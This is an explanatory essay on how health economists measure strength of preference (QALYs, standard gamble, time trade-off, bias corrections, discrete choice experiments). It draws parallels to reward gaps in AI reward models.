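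The test can barely detect errors in the reward gap for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. If the reward model gives a gap of 10 where the true gap is 5, its predicted choice rate is off by only 0.7 percentage points, less than WildReward's error of 2.76%. Sorting predictions into ten equal bins doesn't help, because every gap above 2.2 falls in the top bin. Yet with β at 1, a gap of 5 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 148, and a gap of 10 multiplies them by 22,000.

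Almost everyone will reject an answer that contains dangerous medical advice or an obvious spelling mistake if the alternative doesn't. Their choices therefore provide almost no evidence about which flaw should produce the larger gap in reward, so developers need to compare the gaps with something else, such as the amounts people say they would pay for the better answer. In simulations, researchers can set the true utilities themselves and check how well the learned gaps match the true ones, using a measure that Kaufmann and colleagues call the Pearson Distance Correlation.

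## How do health economists measure strength of preference?

Health services have to compare very different kinds of benefit. The same money might relieve many people's chronic pain or extend a few people's lives. Knowing that everyone would rather have less pain and a longer life doesn't settle which to pay for. Since about 1970, health economists have developed interviews to measure how much better one state of health is than another.

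### The quality-adjusted life year

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year in full health or its equivalent. To calculate QALYs, economists multiply the time someone spends in a state of health by a weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Ten years in a state with a weight of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY for everyone, however much they want to live.

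Suppose a treatment costs £60,000 and raises a patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years. It gains 10 × 0.2 = 2 QALYs, at £30,000 each. If the untreated state had a weight of 0.6, the treatment would gain only 1 QALY, at £60,000. The two states would still rank in the same order, but the distance between them can decide whether the patient gets the treatment. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which guides decisions about what Britain's National Health Service funds, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The threshold rose by £5,000 in April 2026, and NICE expected to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result, according to OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*.

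Giving an illness a higher weight increases the QALYs gained from drugs that extend life with the illness and reduces those gained from a cure. For example, a drug that lets someone live ten more years with the illness gains 5 QALYs if the weight is 0.5 and 6 if it is 0.6. When NICE assessed a new set of weights in 2026, medicines that extend the lives of people with conditions other than cancer mostly became more cost-effective, while treatments for some chronic and disabling conditions risked becoming less so. NICE confirmed in August that it would adopt the new weights, as the pharmaceutical trade body ABPI reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

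These weights are for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health in terms of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The latest version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, giving 3,125 possible states, too many for anyone to value in an interview. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) report 1,200 interviews with a representative sample of British adults. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model turned the answers into a full set of weights.

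### The standard gamble

The standard gamble applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries to health. An interviewer describes a health state, such as back pain that makes it hard to work, and asks someone to imagine living with it for the rest of their life. The alternative is a treatment that either restores full health or kills them immediately. *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement* (Eckert, Fife and Carter, 2023) quotes a wording in which the person would live equally long with the illness or after a successful treatment.

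The interviewer then varies the chance of success, often switching between high and low values. The person might accept the treatment at 95%, refuse it at 60%, accept it at 90% and refuse it at 70%. If they can't decide at 80%, the interviewer has found the point of indifference, where the treatment and the illness are equally good. With p as the chance of success at that point, expected utility gives

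u(illness) = p × u(full health) + (1 − p) × u(dead) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The illness therefore has a utility of 0.8, four fifths of the way from dead to full health, so for this person the loss from dying would be four times the gain from a cure. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (Wiedermann and Frick, 2014) uses the same value to illustrate the method.

The answer is a risk utility. The derivation works only if the person values gambles at their expected utility, but it doesn't require any assumption about how the value of life depends on its length, because the illness and full health would last equally long.

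### The time trade-off

George Torrance and colleagues developed the time trade-off in the early 1970s. It replaces the standard gamble's risk of death with a shorter life, and it is easier to administer, as Krabbe (2013) notes in *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*. The interviewer might ask someone to choose between ten years with frequent headaches and a shorter time in full health, each followed by death. The interviewer changes the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. If this happens at seven years, life with the headaches gets a weight of 7/10 = 0.7.

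Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, set out the assumptions behind this division. The value of a life spent in one state is the state's weight, w, multiplied by L(T), the value of living for T years. Full health has a weight of 1, so indifference means that

w × L(10) = 1 × L(7), which gives w = L(7) / L(10)

The true weight is 0.7 only if the value of life is proportional to its length. If someone cares more about the near future than about later years, seven years are worth more than 70% of ten years to them, so the true weight is above 0.7.

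The weight must also be the same however long the state lasts. Someone who would accept seven healthy years in place of ten with headaches should accept fourteen in place of twenty. Eckert and colleagues note that people's answers often violate this rule. Someone might barely mind a month of headaches but dread twenty years of them, and a single weight can't represent both attitudes.

The time trade-off infers strength of preference from a choice that involves no gamble, like the swaps of household appliances that Suppes and Winet imagined. It measures how much lifetime a person would give up for better health, so its result may differ from the standard gamble's, even for someone who answers both questions perfectly.

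### States worse than dead

Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years unable to walk and in extreme pain. In an ordinary time trade-off, they give up all ten healthy years, which shows only that the state's weight is 0 or less. Researchers asked a different version of the question for such states. It often produced extremely negative weights, which they rescaled by arbitrary rules so that none was below −1.

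Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested the method that current EQ-5D studies use instead. Every question starts as an ordinary time trade-off. If someone gives up all ten years, the interviewer adds ten years in full health before the illness begins. The choice is now between a life of T healthy years and a life of ten healthy years followed by ten years of illness. If value is proportional to time, indifference means that

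T = 10 + 10 × w, which gives w = (T − 10) / 10

If the person is indifferent when T is 6, they would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten years of illness that follow, so the illness has a weight of −0.4. The lowest possible weight is −1, for someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the illness. Anyone who finds the illness even worse also gets −1.

The extra question adds the assumption that the value of the ten years of illness doesn't depend on what comes before them. This assumption fails if the healthy years make the illness more bearable or harder to accept.

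In Janssen and colleagues' test, 121 people in the Netherlands valued ten health states. A state with only slight mobility problems got an average weight of 0.95. The worst state, which included being unable to walk, extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression, averaged −0.10. People disagreed widely about this state, with a standard deviation of 0.61 and many answers clustered at 0 and −1.

Interviewers seem to be important. In an earlier online study with 6,222 people, most respondents settled on an answer within four steps, and many answers were exactly 0, the value for being dead, even for fairly mild states. With an interviewer, the typical person took seven steps and a little over a minute per state. Almost everyone said the task was easy to understand, but 60% found it hard to decide exactly where the two lives became equally good.

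### Rating scales and trade-offs between people

A visual analogue scale is a line whose ends stand for very good and very bad health. People mark where each health state belongs on the line, and the position of the mark is the state's score. If they space the marks so that equal distances represent equal differences in how good the states seem, the scale measures felt value. People don't choose between options, so they don't have to consider what they would give up for better health. Wiedermann and Frick argue that researchers should use the scores only to rank states, partly because a state's score can depend on which other states people rate alongside it.

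The person trade-off asks people to choose between programmes for other patients. Suppose one programme gives 100 healthy people an extra year of life, and another frees some number of people from a chronic illness for a year. If someone thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile when the second one helps 400 people, then

100 × 1 = 400 × (1 − w)

so the illness has a weight of 0.75. This measures how people think a health service should distribute benefits, which may differ from what they want for themselves. For example, someone who would personally risk death to escape an illness might still put saving other people's lives first. Erik Nord gave the method its name, though Krabbe notes that Donald Patrick and colleagues had used it earlier.

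### Do the methods agree?

If these methods all measured the same quantity, they should give the same state the same value. Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997) checked this in *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods*. They had 104 students, most of them studying medicine, value 13 states from an earlier version of the EQ-5D. To make the methods easier to compare, they set 0 at the worst imaginable health, instead of at dead, and 100 at the best imaginable health. The average values for four of the states were:

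| State of health | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems with usual activities | 95.6 | 92.6 | 73.4 |
| Some problems with self-care, usual activities and anxiety or depression | 81.7 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| Severe pain, and some problems with mobility, usual activities and anxiety or depression | 65.2 | 59.0 | 31.1 |
| Severe problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities and pain, and some anxiety or depression | 34.4 | 27.8 | 10.7 |

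The standard gamble gave the highest average for all 13 health states, the time trade-off gave slightly lower averages, and the rating scale gave far lower ones. But all three methods ranked the states in nearly the same order.

The rating scale orders some improvements in health differently from the standard gamble and the time trade-off, so changing its zero point and unit wouldn't remove the disagreement. For example, one treatment might move a patient from the second row to the first, and another might move a patient from the fourth row to the third. These improvements are worth 13.9 and 30.8 points on the standard gamble, and 14.0 and 31.2 on the time trade-off. Both methods make the improvement for the sicker patient more than twice as large. On the rating scale, the improvements are worth 26.4 and 20.4 points, so the healthier patient gains more. A health service that could afford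 only one of these treatments would choose differently depending on which method it used.

With values between 0 and 1, a simple curve described most of the difference between the average ratings and time trade-offs:

rating = 1 − (1 − time trade-off)^0.42

A similar curve linked the ratings to the standard gamble. If ratings measure felt value, this curve is the kind Dyer and Sarin wanted to use to convert felt value into risk utility, and its shape would suggest relative risk aversion. But a dislike of risk can't explain why the time trade-off, which involves no gamble, also gave much higher values than the ratings.

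The curve also varies between studies. Torrance's 1976 data gave an exponent of 0.62, compared with 0.42 for Krabbe and colleagues. A time trade-off value of 0.79 would correspond to a rating of 0.62 with Torrance's exponent and 0.48 with Krabbe and colleagues'. A curve that fits averages also does not work well for individuals. Across students, standard gamble and time trade-off values for the same state had a correlation of about 0.69, but ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with either method.

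The students used the rating scale most consistently. When one state was at least as good as another in every respect and better in at least one, they put the pair in the wrong order 2.0% of the time with ratings, 4.3% with the time trade-off and 4.6% with the standard gamble. The figure was 7.4% for willingness to pay, which Krabbe and colleagues measured by asking what share of a monthly budget the students would give up to return to good health. These averages give more weight to pairs that are further apart. Ratings are therefore less noisy, but the distances between states can still be wrong even when people rate them consistently.

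Researchers usually report the same order as in the students' answers, with the standard gamble highest, then the time trade-off, then the rating scale, but the evidence is stronger for some parts of this order than for others. *Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2008) combined 27 studies in which the same people had used more than one method. Ratings were lower than standard gamble values by about a quarter of a standard deviation of the differences between them. But ratings and time trade-off values were about equal on average, even though the analysis included Krabbe and colleagues' experiment, where they were far apart.

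The gap between the standard gamble and the time trade-off is usually small. *Do we agree on health state outcomes* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026) reviewed 12 studies, six of which compared these two methods. The time trade-off gave the lower average in five of the six, though by only 0.001 in one. In the largest, 500 South Koreans valued 46 hypothetical states at 0.50 on average with the time trade-off and 0.54 with the standard gamble. The gap between the time trade-off and visual analogue scales varied widely across the two studies that compared them. Patients with cervical cancer valued their health at about 0.8 by either method, whereas patients with epilepsy valued theirs at 0.92 with the time trade-off and 0.74 with the visual analogue scale.

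Even a small gap can matter for funding. In one of the studies, 59 Norwegian patients with chronic lung disease valued their own health at 0.80 with the time trade-off and 0.86 with the standard gamble. Suppose a treatment costing £50,000 would give such a patient ten years of full health instead of ten years with the disease. With the time trade-off, the treatment gains 2 QALYs at £25,000 each, the bottom of NICE's range. With the standard gamble, it gains 1.4 QALYs at about £35,700 each, just above the top.

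## How biased are those measurements, and can the biases be corrected?

Health economists used to attribute the gap between standard gamble and time trade-off values to people caring less about later years, which lowers only the time trade-off values. If that were the whole explanation, the standard gamble would match people's preferences at least as well as the time trade-off, but several studies had found that it matched them less well. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, suggested that people don't maximize expected utility when they answer these questions, and that this affects the two methods differently.

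### Four biases

Bleichrodt drew on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Each further year gained or lost matters less than the one before. People also treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. The table shows how Bleichrodt expected each bias to affect the values:

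| Bias | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Caring less about later years | No effect | Too low |
| Scale compatibility | Could go either way | Too high |

Probability weighting tends to push standard gamble values up, because people underweight probabilities above roughly 35%, and most answers fall in that range. Suppose living with an illness is worth 0.7 to someone. They should accept a treatment with a 70% chance of success, but if 70% feels like 55%, they will hold out for a better chance, and the interviewer will record a value above 0.7.

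Loss aversion makes people reluctant to give things up. In a time trade-off, they imagine having the illness for ten years, so they see better health as a gain and a shorter life as a loss, and they give up too few years. In a standard gamble, they see death as the loss, so they demand too high a chance of a cure.

Scale compatibility is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever the answer is measured in. The answer to a time trade-off is a number of years, so people give extra weight to years over health and again give up too few of them. To separate this from loss aversion, we could reverse the question and ask how many years with the illness would be as good as seven healthy years. People would now be giving up health, so loss aversion should make the value too low, while scale compatibility should still make it too high.

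When a standard gamble asks people for a probability, they might focus on the chance of a cure, which lowers the value, or on the risk of death or the certainty of the illness, which both raise it. Van Osch and Stiggelbout (2007), in *The construction of standard gamble utilities*, asked 45 people to think aloud as they valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis. For every state, people talked more about the risk of death than about the chance of good health. Those who focused more on death also tended to give higher values (a correlation of 0.40). This suggests an upward bias, although people who are especially unwilling to risk their lives would also talk more about dying.

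The standard gamble's biases therefore mostly add up, while the time trade-off's biases partly cancel out. Bleichrodt warned that correcting the time trade-off only for people's lower concern about later years could make it less accurate, by removing the one bias that offsets the others.

### Correcting a standard gamble

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed correcting the answers with a formula. Let u be the value of the illness, on a scale from 0 for dead to 1 for full health. If the illness is the reference point, a successful treatment gains 1 − u and a failed one loses u. Let w(p) be the weight a person gives to a probability p, and let λ be their loss aversion, the number of times more heavily a loss counts than an equal gain. They are indifferent when

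w(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w(1 − p) × u

which gives

u = w(p) / (w(p) + λ × w(1 − p))

If the person takes probabilities at face value and has no loss aversion, u equals p, the chance of success at which they are indifferent. If losses count twice as much as gains and the person is indifferent at a 90% chance of success, u is 0.9 / (0.9 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.82, not 0.90.

*Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) also corrects for probability weighting, using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. In those estimates, loss aversion (λ) is 2.25 and the weighting curves differ slightly for gains and losses. A 90% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.71 and a 10% chance of a loss gets 0.17. Together with λ, these weights reduce the value from 0.90 to 0.65.

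The size of the correction depends heavily on the reference point. With the same estimates, the formulas give:

| Reference point | Raw value of 0.70 | Raw value of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| The illness | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Death | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Full health | 0.67 | 0.83 |

If people judge outcomes relative to death, every other outcome is a gain, so loss aversion has no effect. If they judge them relative to full health, the illness and death are both losses, and the loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out.

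Most researchers assume that the illness is the reference point, because it stays fixed while the interviewer varies the gamble. Among comments that revealed a reference point, van Osch and Stiggelbout found that 52% used the illness, 45.5% used full health and 2.5% used death. They concluded that the formula that treats the illness as the reference point is the right one. But if nearly half of these comments used full health, that formula probably corrects many people's answers far too much.

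### Correcting a time trade-off

Suppose someone is indifferent between ten years with an illness and seven healthy years. By choosing the healthy years, they gain 1 − u in each of the seven years and lose three years worth u each. If every year counts equally, indifference means that

7 × (1 − u) = λ × 3 × u

Without loss aversion, u is 0.70. If losses count double, it is 7/13, or 0.54.

A person who gives up one year in ten has a raw value of 0.90, which this formula corrects to 0.82, the same as for the standard gamble. Correcting for loss aversion alone always changes equal raw values from the two methods by the same amount. Loss aversion may make the values from both methods too high, but it can't by itself explain why the two methods give different values for the same person.

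The value of additional years is harder to correct, because even the direction of the correction depends on where we start counting. If people care less about later years, a life of T years might be worth T^0.8, the median curve in van Osch and colleagues' study. Seven years would then be worth 0.7^0.8 = 0.75 times as much as ten years, so the raw value of 0.70 would be too low, as Bleichrodt expected.

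Prospect theory instead starts from the full ten years and counts the years given up as losses. If the first year lost hurts most, losing three years is more than 30% as bad as losing all ten. With an exponent of 0.76 for losses, it is 0.3^0.76 = 0.40 times as bad, so the remaining seven years are worth 0.60. The raw value of 0.70 is now too high.

Lipman and colleagues (2022) list discounting, or caring less about later years, as one cause of upward bias. But by their own formula, which divides the value of seven years by the value of ten, discounting biases values downward. The average effect may be small either way. Van Osch and colleagues found no significant change in average values after correcting for discounting, and van der Pol and Roux report an average adjustment of about 0.03 in *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*.

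### An experiment with students

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, were the first to correct both methods for probability weighting, loss aversion and the changing value of additional years together. They recruited 99 business students in Rotterdam and excluded two for refusing to give up any years of life. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and valued three health states with each method.

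The students also chose between medicines with uncertain effects on how long they would live, which let the researchers estimate each student's biases separately. For loss aversion, suppose a student is indifferent between no change and an even chance of gaining five years or losing three. The student also finds an even chance of gaining five years as good as gaining two for certain, and an even chance of losing three years as bad as losing one for certain. Gaining two years must then be as good as losing one is bad, whatever weight the student gives to a 50% chance, so λ is 2.

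To measure the value of years gained and lost, the researchers built ladders of equally valuable steps, like those in Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiment with money. They found the probability weights by asking participants which sure gain or loss they valued the same as each gamble, using gambles with chances from 10% to 90%.

The median λ was 2, but it varied widely. A quarter of the students had a λ of 1 or less, and another quarter had one above 3.5. The average values before and after correction were:

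| State of health | Raw time trade-off | Raw standard gamble | Corrected time trade-off | Corrected standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with mobility and usual activities | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Moderate problems with mobility, slight problems with usual activities and pain | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Severe pain, moderate problems with mobility and usual activities, slight problems with self-care | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

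The raw values from the two methods differed significantly for all three states (p < 0.001), but the corrected values did not differ significantly for any of them (p > 0.09).

These corrections are large enough to change funding decisions. Suppose a treatment costs £100,000 and gives a patient ten years in full health instead of ten years in the mildest of the three states. With the raw standard gamble value, it gains 2.5 QALYs at £40,000 each, above NICE's range. With the corrected value, it gains 4.9 QALYs at about £20,000 each, below the range. The correction also reduces the gain from a drug that lets someone live ten more years in that mildest state, from 7.5 QALYs to 5.1.

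### Does agreement show that the corrections are right?

Two methods that agree after correction may be measuring the same thing, but a difference that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that they agree. For the most severe state, the remaining difference of about 0.04 had a p-value above 0.09, so its 95% confidence interval must extend to at least 0.08, almost two thirds of the original difference. Correction also made the answers more variable in most cases, which makes differences harder to detect. Still, the average differences shrank by 69% to 86%, so the added variability isn't the only reason they lost significance.

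The agreement also depended on how the researchers estimated the biases. They got the values in the table by joining each student's measured points with straight lines. When they instead fitted standard smooth curves to the same data, significant differences of 0.09 to 0.11 remained.

Agreement between the methods is an especially poor test of the correction for loss aversion, because this correction lowers both methods' values by about the same amount. When Lipman and colleagues applied it alone, the average for the mildest state fell from 0.665 to 0.537 with the time trade-off and from 0.750 to 0.630 with the standard gamble, so the two averages remained about as far apart as before. Correcting only for probability weighting lowered the standard gamble average to 0.643, much closer to the uncorrected time trade-off average. Doubling or halving everyone's λ would change the corrected values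 considerably without necessarily making the methods disagree. Yet the correction for loss aversion accounts for most of the reduction in the time trade-off values.

Judging corrections by how well they agree with another method can favour the wrong formula. Van Osch and colleagues corrected the standard gamble for each of the three reference points and compared the results with the time trade-off. The formula that assumes people start from death agreed best, although hardly any of the participants who thought aloud seemed to start there. The formula that assumes people start from the illness gave values well below the time trade-off. They still preferred it on theoretical grounds and concluded that the time trade-off was also too high. At the time, they had no way to correct the time trade-off for loss aversion.

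Doctor and colleagues came to a different conclusion in their review of 27 studies. They found that corrected standard gambles agreed with rating scales, which already agreed on average with uncorrected time trade-offs. They took this as support for the formulas, and as a sign that the biases in the time trade-off largely cancel. But in the experiment with students, the two methods agreed at values far below the raw time trade-off, so the two studies imply different values for the same illness. It isn't clear which is closer to the truth, because the studies differ in many ways. For example, Doctor and colleagues applied the formulas to averages instead of individual answers.

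The students' values were also unusually low even before correction. The official Dutch value for the mildest state is 0.876, compared with 0.665 from the students' raw time trade-offs and 0.492 after correction. Lipman and colleagues suggest that the use of young, healthy students and the wording of the questions contributed to this. Of the 97 students, 29 valued at least one state below another that was worse in some respects and better in none. Excluding them didn't change the main results.

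### A test on the public

In 2022 Lipman and colleagues tried the correction on 150 members of the Dutch public, who valued six health states in interviews lasting about an hour. They used only the time trade-off, so they couldn't test whether two methods agreed. Instead, they showed people the values implied by their answers, explained how health services use such values, and let people change them with a slider.

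The researchers also extended the correction to states worse than dead, where people choose between a shorter healthy life and ten healthy years followed by ten years of illness. If the longer life is the reference point, all the years people give up are losses and λ cancels out, so the state is worth −0.4 to someone who is indifferent when the shorter life is six years. If the reference point is ten healthy years, λ multiplies that value, so a λ of 2 gives −0.8.

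The average values for four of the states were:

| State of health | Raw | After people's own changes | Corrected, starting from the longer life | Corrected, starting from ten healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with usual activities | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Moderate problems with self-care, usual activities and anxiety or depression | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Severe problems with self-care, usual activities and pain, moderate anxiety or depression, slight problems with mobility | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −1.88 |
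| The worst level of every problem | −0.68 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −3.41 |

For the worst state, the choice of reference point matters far more than the original answers. At a value of −0.94, a year in this state cancels out slightly less than a year in full health, while at −3.41 it cancels out more than three years. Nobody knows which reference point people use for these questions.

The downward trend in the corrected values came entirely from loss aversion. Differences in how people weighted time largely cancelled out, with 37% giving more weight to earlier years and 49% to later ones.

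Between 38% and 69% of people left their values unchanged, depending on the state. Most of those who changed their values moved them in the direction the correction predicted, which is some evidence that the bias is real. But on average, the revised values remained above the corrected ones, so the formula may correct too much. People may also have stayed close to the number on the screen because they had just seen it, and the slider didn't go below −1.

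The experiment also casts doubt on whether loss aversion is stable enough to use in a formula for individuals. The researchers measured everyone's λ twice, once with an expected life of 10 more years and once with 20. The medians were similar, at 2 and 1.88, but only 75% of people fell into the same category (loss-averse, neutral or more sensitive to gains) both times, and 60% would have done so by chance. Other researchers have argued that loss aversion depends on context and disappears when little is at stake. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that those studies used a definition that may not separate loss aversion from other parts of prospect theory.

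### Should we correct people's answers at all?

Suppose a patient would accept an operation only if it had at least a 90% chance of success. If we assume that losses count double for this patient, the correction puts the value of living with the illness at 0.82. A doctor who relied on the corrected value would recommend an operation with an 85% chance of success, even though the patient would refuse it.

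Bleichrodt thinks such corrections are justified because treatment decisions should follow expected utility, and biased values lead to biased decisions. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend using corrected values when it isn't possible to discuss the inconsistencies with the person.

*Merely Means Paternalist?* (Thoma, 2023) argues against this approach, even granting that expected utility is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately. One objection is that loss aversion may be part of what a person cares about. In van Osch and Stiggelbout's interviews, a 41-year-old woman refused the gamble because she had four children to care for, the youngest aged ten. Her reluctance to risk death doesn't look like a mistake, but a formula with a standard λ would reduce her answer like everyone else's. Bleichrodt and colleagues accept that if a person has a good reason to treat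 a loss as more serious, the extra weight should count as part of their utility. They want to remove only the effects of question wording. Thoma replies that researchers often can't distinguish the two from choices alone.

Thoma's other main objection is that the correction assumes everyone is relatively risk-neutral, in Dyer and Sarin's terms, and treats any caution not explained by how much they value the outcomes as error. Suppose Cookie Monster values every cookie equally but prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. Maximizing his average felt value would mean choosing the gamble for him, even though his caution is consistent with expected utility theory.

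Thoma proposes instead to fit an expected utility model as closely as possible to a person's choices between gambles, overriding those choices only as much as consistency requires. A single answer to a standard gamble can't be inconsistent on its own, so the patient's 90% would be left unchanged. This is reasonable for a system that acts on one person's behalf under risk, since it needs to respect that person's own caution. It is less helpful to a health service deciding between the standard gamble and the time trade-off. A time trade-off involves no gamble, so the best-fitting model of someone's gambles doesn't show which method to believe when the two conflict.

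Some critics doubt that there is anything to recover. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses Robert Sugden's objection that corrections assume a consistent "latent preference" beneath people's inconsistent choices. If people form their preferences only when someone asks, a formula can't remove the question's influence, because there was no earlier preference for the question to distort. By contrast, *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) argues that a person's welfare consists in getting what they would want if they were properly informed. On that view, we should care about what people would say once they understood the question and its consequences. Showing them the values their answers imply and letting them revise those answers, as Lipman and colleagues did, is a more direct way to find out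 than applying a formula. Researchers could do the same with AI annotators who answer questions about gambles.

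## Can pairwise choices about health be placed on the utility scale?

Time trade-off interviews are expensive, and many people find the questions hard, so health economists have turned to a simpler task. People read descriptions of two health states and choose the one they prefer. Economists analyze these choices with the same kind of model that AI developers use for choices between answers. Researchers have also valued the same states with the time trade-off, so we can check whether the distances between states estimated from choices match the amounts of life that people would give up.

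### Discrete choice experiments

In the mid-1960s the economist Daniel McFadden was studying how officials chose freeway routes. As Krabbe recounts, he proposed a model in which a route's utility depends on attributes such as its length, its cost and the parkland it takes up. Jordan Louviere and others later applied such models to choices between imaginary options that researchers had designed, a method called a discrete choice experiment.

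The options in health are states, each described by a level of severity for every problem in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D. Ramos-Goñi, Rivero-Arias and colleagues (2013), in *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments*, had 400 people in Barcelona make ten choices each. Their logit model gives each level of each problem a coefficient, and a state's score is the sum of its coefficients. The coefficient is −1.44 for extreme pain and −1.13 for being unable to wash or dress. If each is the only problem in its state, the log-odds of choosing the state without pain are 1.44 − 1.13 = 0.31, so the model predicts that 58% of people would choose it.

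Economists call this a latent scale. Like the scale of Bradley-Terry scores, it has an arbitrary zero and a unit that depends on how consistently people choose. The model sets full health at 0 for convenience, and dead has a position on the scale only if people compare it with something else.

### Noise and the unit

Like a reward gap, each coefficient is a difference in value divided by the amount of noise in people's choices. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that they were overlooking this when they compared coefficients from different data sets. Suppose two groups both value relief from pain at 0.2 and relief from anxiety at 0.1, but the noise is 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in the other. The coefficients are 2 and 1 in the more consistent group and 1 and 0.5 in the other, so the more consistent group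 seems to care twice as much about both kinds of relief.

Swait and Louviere proposed a test of whether two groups' coefficients differ only by a common factor. If they do, the groups agree about the relative importance of pain and anxiety. But we can't tell from the test whether the group with larger coefficients chooses more consistently or cares more.

Dividing one coefficient by another removes the noise, as long as the noise was the same in both comparisons. In practice, the noise varies a lot between people. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2010) warn in *Using discrete choice experiments to understand preferences for quality of life* that models give biased estimates if they handle this variation wrongly.

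*Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation* (Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk, 2024) measured how much 1,017 Americans differed in the consistency of their choices. In its model, a typical person chooses the better of two options 94% of the time when the difference between them is worth one healthy year. That falls to 77% for someone one standard deviation less consistent and rises to 99.7% for someone one standard deviation more consistent.

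Allowing for such differences changed the values considerably. A model that treated everyone alike put the worst EQ-5D state at −0.588, while one that let people differ put it at −0.180. The change was similar in a second sample of 1,229 people, from −0.545 to −0.191. Noise may not explain the whole change, because the model that let people differ also let them vary in how much they discount later years.

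### Anchoring the scale

QALYs set full health at 1 and dead at 0, so economists must anchor the latent scale to those two points. They can do this by including dead among the options. The people in Barcelona also said whether each state they saw was worse than being dead, and a model of all these answers gave dead a coefficient of −6.49. Dividing every coefficient by 6.49 puts dead one unit below full health. Extreme pain, with a coefficient of −1.21 in this model, then lowers the value of a year by 0.19, and the worst state is worth 0.10.

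Some people would always rather be alive, however ill they were, so no finite gap in utility between being ill and being dead fits their choices. Rowen, Brazier and Van Hout (2014), in *A Comparison of Methods for Converting DCE Values*, note that 15% of people in the British EQ-5D study rated no state worse than dead, compared with 66% for another questionnaire, the SF-6D. In Barcelona, only 195 people rated any state worse than dead in the choice task. Using their answers alone lowered the estimated value of the worst state from 0.10 to just below 0.

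Researchers can take the value of the worst state from a time trade-off instead of asking about death. Ramos-Goñi and colleagues used a version in which ten healthy years come before five years of illness. It put the worst state at −0.535, or 1.535 below full health. On the latent scale from choices between states alone, the worst state is 6.49 below full health (the match with the coefficient for dead is a coincidence). Dividing the latent values by 4.23 (6.49 / 1.535) makes the two distances equal, and extreme pain now lowers the value of a year by 0.34. *Preference-based scoring algorithm to estimate societal utilities* (2026) uses a similar calculation to score cognitive impairment in schizophrenia.

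This makes every value depend on a single trade-off, which may be inaccurate. Rowen and colleagues proposed two alternatives that use more trade-offs. In mapping, researchers value a handful of states with the time trade-off, plot the averages against the latent scores, and use the line of best fit to convert all the other scores. A hybrid model fits the choices and the individual trade-offs together. It assumes that the same weights for pain, mobility and so on determine both, and estimates one extra number to convert between the scales. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) used a hybrid model to build an EQ-5D value set for England from interviews in which 996 people each completed ten trade-offs and seven choices.

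Researchers can also add a length of life to each option. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* (Bansback, Hole and colleagues, 2014) did this with 1,799 people in the UK. This is a time trade-off presented as choices, and a simple version also assumes that the value of life is proportional to its length. In Jumamyradov and colleagues' simpler model, T years are instead worth T^0.44, which would raise a weight of 0.70 to 0.86.

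### How well do the values match?

Stolk, Oppe and colleagues (2010), in *Discrete Choice Modeling for the Quantification of Health States*, had 209 students in Rotterdam do both tasks. Each student made 18 choices between states from the earlier, three-level EQ-5D, said whether they would rather be dead than live in each state, and valued 17 states with the time trade-off. The table compares average trade-off values with the values that the choice models predict:

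| State of health | Time trade-off | Choices, anchored on worst state | Choices, anchored on dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some pain | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Some problems of every kind | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Severe problems with mobility, some with self-care and usual activities | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Severe pain | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Severe pain and severe anxiety or depression | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
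| Severe problems of every kind | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

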